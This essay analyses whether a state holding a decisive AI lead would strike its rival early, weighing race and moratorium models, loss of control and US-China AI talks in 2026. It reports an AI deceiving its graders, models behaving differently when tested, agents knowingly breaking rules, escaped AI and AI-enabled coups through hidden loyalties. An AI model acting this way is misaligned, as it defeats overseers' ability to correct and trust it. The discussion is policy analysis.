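In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites, far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and overwhelming strength in the Caribbean. China would have none of these advantages in a confrontation over American data centres. Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted, which gave both sides time to negotiate. There is no obvious equivalent of a blockade against software, although cutting off chip supplies might come close. The crisis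 ended partly because Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and no American president has invaded it since. The crisis therefore supports the prediction that a frightened government would take enormous risks, but it also suggests that the government would look for an alternative to attacking.

Taiwan could make the decision easier. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over the island.

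### What Beijing and Washington seem to believe

American officials talk in public as if they were in a race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. Yet the same government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the next few months would decide the fate of the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the equipment. American officials probably want to lead in AI without expecting the kind of victory Alexander describes.

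The evidence about China is thinner. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and they see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", including technology companies that benefit from it. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly do not think China is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. They regard the competition as gradual and think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney says influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's type of AI model will lead to superintelligence.

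All of this comes from public statements and outside observation, and a secret project would leave few traces in either. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that they are describing China's public behaviour, and they warn that China could feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Still, several lines of evidence suggest that in 2026 Beijing sees the danger as far too small to justify anything like missile strikes.

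This calm counts against premise 5 for now, but it could make a later panic worse. Delaney expects restraint partly because China may be confident that it can catch up quickly. If China had not been racing when it became alarmed, it would lose that confidence, because it would be further behind, with fewer chips and little time. Sabotage might then be its only option.

### Whether China would try to topple the United States

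If China led, America would be the rival and would have to estimate *u*. Panickssery argues in *China Derangement Syndrome* that many Americans greatly overestimate it. He writes that China has never attacked a country it does not border, has one foreign military base and one mutual-defence treaty, and spends 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces, half the American share. It has settled most of its land borders peacefully, often taking the smaller part of the disputed territory. It also promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

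Some of this is too generous. Panickssery writes that, as far as he can tell, China has never tried to overthrow a foreign government by covert means, but under Mao it armed communist rebels in Burma and supported others in Malaya and Thailand. He also gives a good argument against his own view, which is that countries may seem peaceful because they are weak. In 1895 a European could have pointed to America's tiny army and distance from Europe as proof that its industrial growth was harmless, and would soon have been wrong. One reader of his essay goes further, saying China would "obviously" take over the world if a monopoly on superintelligence made it easy and nearly free.

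China's record is therefore some evidence of what it would do with ordinary power, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage. The same is true of America, but its record is worse. In Alexander's example America leads, so Chinese officials have to estimate *u*, and they can start from O'Rourke's count of 70 American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. They can also read Americans who openly discuss using AI to undermine autocracies. Delaney gives them reason to worry that even a well-meaning American government might decide to weaken China before China caught up.

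## Ask whether the first mover would control the AI it uses

In this argument, Alexander treats the superintelligence as a weapon that does what its owner wants. But unlike a bomb, an AI could have aims of its own, and in a campaign against a foreign government it would make thousands of decisions that nobody had time to check. If its aims differed from its owner's, the first mover could defeat its rival and then find that it had lost control of the AI.

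### Why haste makes obedience less likely

The alignment problem is the task of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons why it is hard. First, developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour that looks like what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Second, developers can see what a system does in training but mostly not why, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour.

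In *Without Specific Countermeasures* (2022), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a company whose AI learns that it earns the most approval by looking good to the people who grade it, even if that means deceiving them. The AI behaves well as long as they can correct it.

A first mover that acted "right away" would be giving a dangerous job to a system perhaps only weeks old, whereas people usually try a new technology on small jobs first. More testing would only partly help, because the best systems can often tell when they are in a test and sometimes behave differently as a result. Unlike any test, the real operation would give the AI access to the rival's networks and perhaps to its owner's armed forces, so disobedience might succeed for the first time.

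Rendall and colleagues cite incident reports from 2026 of AI agents knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them. Those agents were far from superintelligent, but developers who cannot reliably control them have little reason to trust a much stronger successor with an attack on a government.

Nobody knows how likely a loss of control would be. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI was a large threat to human survival or that it was no threat.

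### What a 30% chance of losing control would do

Suppose the first mover would have a 95% chance of success with an obedient AI, but has a 30% chance of losing control of it. Its overall chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%. The rival's government might still fall if the first mover lost control of the AI, but the first mover would not decide what replaced it.

In the main example of the rule for choosing between acting and waiting, the best bargain the rival could credibly offer was worth 0.64. Acting would still be slightly better if we ignored the harm of losing control. If that harm equals the value of everything the two states dispute, acting is better only when the chance of losing control is below about 16%. If the harm is ten times as large, the limit is about 3%. An AI that escaped and threatened human survival would do far more harm than that.

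These limits assume that waiting carries no such risk, which makes waiting look better than it is. But they show that an unreliable AI can remove the case for acting even when the rival is almost defenceless.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also make it unwise. States race because they think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a project to build it faces three dangers: rivals may go to war to stop it, its developers may lose control of the AI, and the people who keep control may become too powerful for their own country's institutions to restrain. A project with an 80% chance of getting past each danger would have about a 51% chance of getting past all three.

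They argue that a loss of control would be both more harmful and more likely if the AI gave a decisive advantage, though they do not estimate how likely it is. It would be more harmful because an AI able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces could threaten its owner too. It would be more likely because the AI would have to outclass both the rival's army and its AI, which probably requires extremely fast improvement. That would leave little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones.

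The first half of this is hard to dispute, but the second depends on the route. A specialised hacking tool might do decisive damage without the broad abilities that make a superintelligence hard to control, though it would be less useful for choosing and installing a new government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above about 11%. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth so much in the example; at 3 instead of 10, it would be 50%.

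*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) develops the objection about control further, using AGI to mean AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Racing also leads companies to move people and computing power away from safety. Much safety research consists of tests that warn of danger, and these are of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one.

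They add that solving alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they list. The others are misuse of an obedient AI, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Dealing with these takes laws and agreements, which faster AI research does little to speed up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs are less favourable to restraint than Katzke and Futerman's. After they allow for the dangers of racing and for doubts about a decisive advantage, a state gets 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not the state races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so the case for restraint depends on holding back making the rival less likely to race. If the rival has a 40% chance of holding back when the state races, the state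 does better by holding back only if this raises the chance above 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state can influence its rival in this way, and they take no position on what it should do if the rival is certain to race. They also note that disasters such as human extinction may be much worse than losing to the rival, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

Both papers are about racing to build the AI, whereas Alexander's first mover already has it. The concern about control applies at least as strongly to using the AI, because an AI running an operation has more opportunities to do harm than one in a laboratory. The hope that both sides will hold back is less relevant by then, since one side has already built the AI.

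### How racing teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard mathematical model of this trade-off. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

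A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, but it also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

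safety = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger *μ* means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* set to 2, so the largest possible difference in skill is worth twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
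|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by skipping precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it took more care, a rival with no precautions would overtake it. Alexander's first mover has a narrow lead over a rival it fears, which is close to the worst case in this model.

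Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team taking risks is then less likely to win. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, publishing every team's capability can be safer than having each team know only its own.

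### What later models changed

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level only once. Later models change this and other assumptions, and several lead to different conclusions about knowledge or fear.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but may compete harder when they learn they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of victory. Premise 1, that superintelligence would be decisive, therefore suggests a more dangerous race.

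Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask in *Safety Not Guaranteed* when a state uses a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state waits at least until it has caught up. If hostility is high, it may not wait, and may be the first to use an unsafe system. Alexander instead expects the leader to be under pressure to go first.

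The number of competitors still seems to matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a bigger disaster makes anyone more careful. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it does not. If a misaligned AI would ruin everyone no matter who built it, a state suffers the same ruin whether it or its rival deploys first. The size of the disaster therefore cancels out of the state's comparison, leaving only the prize for winning. Tan calls the resulting conditions a "suicide region", in which rational states deploy an AI even though they expect a net loss.

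The harm from a disaster cancels out of the comparison only if waiting does not change the chance of one. Suppose deploying now carries a 30% risk. If the rival would certainly deploy with the same 30% risk while the first country waited, the harm cancels out. If waiting reduces the overall risk to 20%, because the rival is more careful or might wait too, the benefit of waiting grows with the size of the disaster. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that second place is worth almost nothing. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race begins and can settle on cooperation if the harm from losing control would outweigh the benefit of being first.

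*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that fear can restrain competitors even without an agreement. In its model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low, and may race or hold back when it is intermediate. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

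Suppose, in their model, that racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and that safety research advances at half the speed of a race. The risk then counts as high if racing brings an effective risk of disaster above 10% a year, because both firms do better by advancing only as fast as safety research. But restraint also requires each firm to expect to lose by racing ahead alone. If firms can hide their progress for a while, they can build a larger lead before the other responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Knowing each other's progress therefore makes the race safer in this model, the opposite of the 2013 result.

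The firms in the model earn profits all along and can lose them, whereas Alexander's first mover is competing for a single, enormous prize, so his case is closer to Tan's. Whether restraint is possible depends partly on whether governments believe premise 1, because those that think second place is tolerable have more reason to be careful.

### When waiting is the greater risk

A first mover that waits to test its AI may give a less careful rival time to deploy one. Suppose the first mover can act now with a 30% chance of losing control, or spend two months on tests that reduce the chance to 10%. Suppose also that if the rival deploys first, it has a 50% chance of losing control of its own system. Waiting is then safer as long as the rival has less than an even chance of deploying within those two months. With a three-month lead, that chance should be fairly small, unless the first mover's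 spies are wrong about the rival's progress.

The calculation changes if the first mover fears an obedient Chinese superintelligence as much as one that nobody controls. Any Chinese success then counts as a disaster, and waiting is better only if the chance of Chinese success is below about 22%. Katzke and Futerman give a similar example to explain why a state might go first. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds the superintelligence, even though doing so risks human survival.

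Acting early reduces the danger from the rival only if it actually stops the rival's project. That does not obviously require regime change.

### Using the first AI to stop the others

The best-known case for early use comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that even if one group builds an AI it can control, other groups will soon be able to build one that destroys the world. He concludes that the first group has to use its AI for a "pivotal act", one large task that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI, although he says he would not choose that task.

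A pivotal act would not have to remove any government, and its targets would include companies in the first mover's own country. Its motive also differs from the one in Alexander's argument, because it is meant to prevent uncontrolled AI, whoever builds it. But the timing is the same, because the careful group has to act before a careless one catches up.

Yudkowsky's argument does not endorse haste. He thinks the AI must be powerful enough to be dangerous and that its makers must align it correctly on the first critical attempt, but he doesn't think anyone knows how. Katzke and Futerman mention that he has called for an international agreement to halt this work, backed if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres.

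In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to the whole idea of one team shutting down all other AGI projects "forcibly (even if nonviolently)". He thinks the arguments for it are flawed and that adopting the aim harms the institution that adopts it. A company known to be planning such an act would give every competitor and government a reason to sabotage it or to finish first.

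In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes changing humanity's course through many actions by many people and institutions. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and require less extreme risk-taking. A single AI's mistake would also be less likely to determine the outcome.

Yudkowsky and Critch differ mainly over whether institutions could respond in time. A slow process may fail if the next developer is reckless and only three months behind. But if a convincing demonstration would make governments take the danger seriously, a team that acted alone and in secret would lose its best source of help. The argument for a pivotal act is strongest when the first team is trustworthy, its AI is reliable and everyone else is careless. Most teams will probably believe they are in that position, so there is good reason to distrust the belief.

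A more moderate argument is that a country with a temporary monopoly should use it to limit the spread of dangerous AI. Rendall and colleagues report that Aschenbrenner wanted America to build a healthy lead, "cash in" part of it on alignment work, and then use its strong position to establish an international safety regime. This demands less than regime change, since a government could accept limits on the spread of AI and stay in power.

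Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. They think Aschenbrenner assumes that China would not attack before America finished, and that America could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. They also question whether Washington would prioritize safety. If America spent two months of a three-month lead testing the AI, it would have only one month left to negotiate and enforce a worldwide agreement.

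### Who "the first mover" is

Even a perfectly obedient AI might not obey the government, because a company may well have the system before the government understands what it can do. Katzke and Futerman write that a company, a project's leader, or part of the national security establishment could control it. Any of them would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a successful coup far more likely.

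Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone seizing power normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that does their work removes this check. The paper describes three main dangers. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, or a small group could have sole access to AI that is very good at planning, persuasion or hacking.

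As the appendix to *AI 2027* suggests, the methods for a bloodless regime change abroad could also be used at home. They would often be easier to use there, because a faction in Washington would not have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent or network security and might already control some of the systems it needed.

Secrecy and haste increase this risk. A government preparing a surprise operation would tell few people about it, and legislators and courts could not restrain a system they did not know existed. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make tyranny permanent. Rendall and colleagues argue against him that an American monopoly on it could also empower a dictator inside America.

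Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. This would make a coup at home harder, but it would also make the AI less useful to Alexander's first mover, because an AI that refused to help overthrow a lawful government at home might refuse to overthrow a foreign one too. Its developers could try to forbid only domestic coups, but then a faction would only have to convince the AI that a domestic opponent was a foreign agent.

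These divisions could delay the use of AI abroad. A president who learned that a company had built a decisive system would have to find out whether it worked and then get control of it, and might worry about the company before China. If the country had a three-month lead, a dispute over who gives the orders could easily outlast it.

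## Find what would reduce the pressure to act early

The rule for choosing between acting now and waiting also shows three ways to make early use less attractive: lowering its chance of success, making its consequences worse for the first mover, or reducing what the first mover loses by waiting. The rival's decision about sabotage depends largely on *u*, the chance that the first mover will use its advantage. Most proposals improve one of these numbers, but several make another worse.

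### Make early use harder and more costly

A rival can do a good deal on its own to reduce the pressure to act early. It can make itself harder to defeat by spreading out its missiles, isolating its command networks and keeping people in charge of its police and army. In the main example of the rule, the first mover had a 95% chance of success and gained by acting at any cost below 0.31. If the rival's precautions cut that chance to 75%, the first mover gains only if the cost is below 0.11. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack also raise the cost of acting.

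These precautions don't require agreement or trust, but they take time. A first mover that sees its rival digging new silos knows its chance of success is about to fall, and that is when acting now looks best. The work is therefore much safer if the rival finishes it before anyone has a decisive AI.

The leading country can reduce the pressure to act early by not undermining its rival's deterrent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, which kept each vulnerable to the other's retaliation. A similar treaty could ban the orbital interceptors in Pimpale's scheme, and everyone would see the launches if a country broke it. But the United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Six months is plenty of warning of a missile shield, which takes years to build, but it gives little protection against a cyberweapon that a country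 can finish in secret.

Mazarr also wants to protect the AI industry by hiding and dispersing its parts, defending them and adding spares. In the earlier sabotage example, the rival attacked if it put *u* above 0.16. If protection cut the chance of successful sabotage from 50% to 20%, the rival would attack only if it put *u* above 0.40. A leader that feels safe from sabotage has one less reason to act early. However, a rival that thinks it is about to lose its last chance of sabotage may attack before the protection is ready.

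### Make promises the rival can believe

Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He suggests that the United States use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that other countries don't conclude it means to subjugate them. Amodei's 2024 strategy instead offered a share of AI's benefits to countries that cooperated.

Promising to share benefits reassures a rival government less than one might expect. In the sabotage example, the rival stood to lose 100. If a fully trusted promise of shared wealth cut that loss to 60, the rival would hold back until *u* reached 0.27. If the rival saw only a 50% chance that America would keep the promise, its expected loss would be 80 and the threshold would be 0.20. Rulers who expect to lose office may not count their country's new wealth as compensation.

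They would care more about a promise to leave their government in place, but the commitment problem makes that promise hard to believe. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, and sees such promises as a baseline for further measures.

A promise is more believable if it is hard to break. America could provide some benefits in advance that it could not easily take back, for example by letting China buy advanced chips. But those chips would help China build its own superintelligence and shorten America's lead, so part of the reassurance would come from America giving up its advantage. That trade may be worthwhile if the American government wants stability more than it wants to win.

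### Stop the advantage from expiring

Countries could agree to limit the computing power they use to train AI and let inspectors check. Training the most capable systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to measure than what a program can do. If the limit stops the rival from catching up, the first mover loses little by waiting. In the earlier comparison, a first mover whose chance of success stayed at 95% could get 0.75 by acting and 1.00 by waiting under the best credible terms.

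Once one side has a decisive AI, however, an agreement locks the other into a helpless position. The rival would have to trust the first mover indefinitely, so it has much more reason to sign before anyone has such an AI.

A limit on computing power also becomes less effective as software improves. If research cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, a system that takes 90,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years. A fixed limit would eventually allow the systems it was meant to prevent, so the countries would have to keep lowering it or restrict the research.

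A country could also cheat on an agreement by running a secret project. If the project needs a year to produce a decisive system and inspectors find it after four months, other countries have eight months to respond. If faster research cuts the year to five months, they have one month. Inspections also put honest countries at risk, because a rival that knows where all their data centres are can plan sabotage more easily.

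*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is the full version of the Plan A that Alexander supports, and it makes this vulnerability part of the plan. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Public research leaves much less of a lead to exploit, but it would also help anyone running a covert project, a problem the plan covers in a separate supplement.

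A joint project would go further and give both countries the same AI. Alexander mentions one as a possible best case. A joint project is also one of seven possible American strategies in a September 2026 RAND paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. Under this strategy, called "Co-Development", the United States would lead a consortium that includes China, with shared governance, pooled computing power and monitoring.

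If both governments jointly control the superintelligence, neither has to fear that the other will get one first. They would still have to agree on what it may do, and China might see an American-led consortium as a form of American dominance. Either country could also use what its scientists learned in the joint project to run a secret one. If the partnership collapsed, the two countries would start a race from nearly equal positions. Even a project that worked perfectly would give its members enormous power over every country outside it.

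### When a moratorium is in each side's interest

A moratorium would halt the development of superintelligence, at least for a time. Critics say no state would join one, because a state that stops while its rival continues lets the rival win. When a public call for a ban appeared in October 2025, one critic noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a superintelligence roadmap the month before, with more than $53 billion of investment.

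In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to dispute this. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban.

Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. There are three possible outcomes for a state:

- It wins safely and gets 1.
- Its rival wins safely and it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
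- The winner loses control of its AI, and both states suffer a loss of *C*.

A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that paused has none. But racing against a state that pauses improves the odds of winning. At the paper's moderate level of uncertainty about the technology, it roughly doubles them, raising an evenly matched state's chance of winning from 50% to 68%.

If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

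*C* > (*W*/*r*)(1 − 1/*b*)(1 − *a*) − 1.

If the rival races, the state does better to pause when

*C* > [*W*(1 − *r*)/*r*](*b* − 1)(1 − *a*) − 1.

Here *r* is the risk from racing (0.15), *b* is the factor by which a state's odds of winning rise if it alone races (about 2.1), and *a* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The table uses these formulas with *W* = 1.

| State | Its chance of winning if both choose alike | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
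|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 50% | *C* above 0.76 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Frontrunner | 80% | Always | *C* above 0.27 |
| Laggard | 20% | *C* above 1.8 | *C* above 4.1 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds". Two equal states both race if *C* is below 0.76 (Preemption) and both pause if it is above 2.2 (Safe Harmony). In between, each will pause if it expects the other to (Trust). If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it (Subversion). In the table's example, this happens when *C* is between 0.27 and 1.8.

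A wider gap therefore makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. The frontrunner will probably win anyway, so it has little to gain from taking risks. The laggard will probably lose unless it takes risks, so it has to fear a disaster much more before it will pause. But once *C* is above 1.8, the unequal states pause even without trusting each other, whereas equal states need trust until *C* reaches 2.2.

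Benefit-sharing helps more here than in the sabotage example. If it reduces *W* from 1 to 0.7, equal states can sustain a pause once *C* is above 0.23, and the laggard's threshold falls from 1.8 to 0.97. Premise 1 of Alexander's argument amounts to assuming that *W* is close to 1. This is a problem for the argument, because governments that believe the premise need a much stronger fear of disaster before they will stop.

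Anyone who thinks racing has a 15% chance of causing human extinction should probably put *C* far above 4, and in the model such a person would always pause. Governments don't pause, probably because they don't believe the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues derive rather loosely from surveys of AI researchers. In the model, a smaller risk also comes with a smaller head start, which keeps the thresholds low. But if a government put the risk at 2% and still thought racing would double its odds, it would join a pause with an equal rival only if *C* were above about 12.

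The model's "pause" is also milder than most people would expect, because after both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk. The paper therefore shows that two states may prefer a safe contest to a dangerous one, but not that they would accept an indefinite halt. It also doesn't show what they would do if a pause ended before anyone had learned to control the AI.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in their model: states choose only once, each government acts as a single person, and the race ends with the first success. They mention verification but don't model it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that the accumulated risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation, so the general idea does not depend on this one model.

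They argue that fear of losing control is rising, and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Most of their evidence on government action is from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In one poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but public concern has not yet changed American government policy much.

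### Three strategies for a country in the lead

Mazarr combines several of these measures in what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. America would promise restraint, improve its intelligence on foreign AI projects, keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, and make its whole society harder to damage. The last measure is the central one, and includes protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity and practising how to work through disruption. America would also keep enough ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. The promises address the rival's fear, and the other measures make an attack less likely to succeed and more harmful to the rival.

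Frelinger and Mueller similarly want a more resilient AI industry that can deter conflict without slowing American progress. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about their proposal, Frelinger blames part of the danger on "self-induced fears" about what AGI will do. If he is right, leaders would reduce the pressure by no longer talking about a winner-takes-all race, and would give up almost nothing.

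The main problem with Mazarr's strategy is that it suits gradual AI progress, which is what he expects. If one country makes a sudden leap instead, a promise of restraint will be hardest to keep just when the other country's defences are out of date. Resilience will still help in that case, but only if it is already in place.

According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy would have America spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. The money would go to safety research, ways to monitor AI at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, updated security agencies and emergency plans. The choice between the seven strategies, which range from a moratorium to American dominance, would depend on five uncertainties, including whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If it is, and America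 thinks it can maintain dominance, acting unilaterally "may be sensible", according to the paper.

This is sound advice for a country that has only itself to consider. Verification tools take years to develop, and most of the cooperative options need them. But Chinese officials cannot easily tell a country that is keeping the option of dominance from one that has chosen it. A promise reassures others by ruling something out, and Freedom of Action is designed to rule out as little as possible, so it does little to lower *u*. It also postpones the hardest decision until America may have only a few months to make it. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly another of RAND's seven strategies, "Acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe.

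Other writers would remove the pressure to act early by making the lead longer. Amodei's 2024 strategy was for democracies to get far enough ahead to bargain from strength. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that keeping America's lead requires strong relationships with the AI companies and regulation that supports innovation. A country years ahead can test its AI and negotiate before it decides anything. There is already some sign of this effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more room to approve talks with China.

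But a lead long enough to calm America would alarm China. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Delaney thinks such a belief is part of why China has shown restraint. If export controls worked well enough to destroy that belief, China would be in the laggard's position in the moratorium model, where stopping looks worst. China would also face a deadline for sabotage, since it would fall further behind each month. And the lead would have to grow a great deal to calm America, because published gaps in 2026 are mostly between three and eight months.

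Of the three, a long lead probably makes the leader most willing to wait and the rival least willing. Mazarr's strategy does more to make the rival willing to wait, provided that progress is slow.

### What governments and companies had done by late 2026

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the alert channel and hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House's deadline for the next meeting is November.

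UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the US and China held a first session of AI talks in September, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and confirmed the next one for 27 November. On 24 November, an opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the second session as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether that session took place.

The incident channel mainly affects fear caused by accidents. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Washington could tell Beijing that this was not an attack. This matters because in the sabotage example, the danger of an escaped AI was enough to push a mildly worried rival into acting. But Beijing would believe the officials only as far as it trusted Washington, since a government that was attacking would also claim it was an accident.

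The two countries also have to decide what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, tells VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would need a shared threshold for telling each other. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), calls for the talks to define major risks and set reporting deadlines, with consequences for failing to report. Such rules would make the channel more useful, but they would not change the balance of power.

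According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. This could make everyone safer by making accidents less likely in both countries. But it might also make the first country with decisive AI more confident that its AI would obey, which would remove one reason for that country to hold back.

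Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. The agreement might prevent a war that a machine starts by mistake, but it would not restrain Alexander's first mover, because in that case the country's leaders decide to act.

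Competition continued in the same week. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the American government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips remotely. That may lengthen the American lead, with the mixed effects described above. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

AI companies have mostly talked about how fast to develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, who could reduce the risk of losing control of AI but do not change any country's lead.

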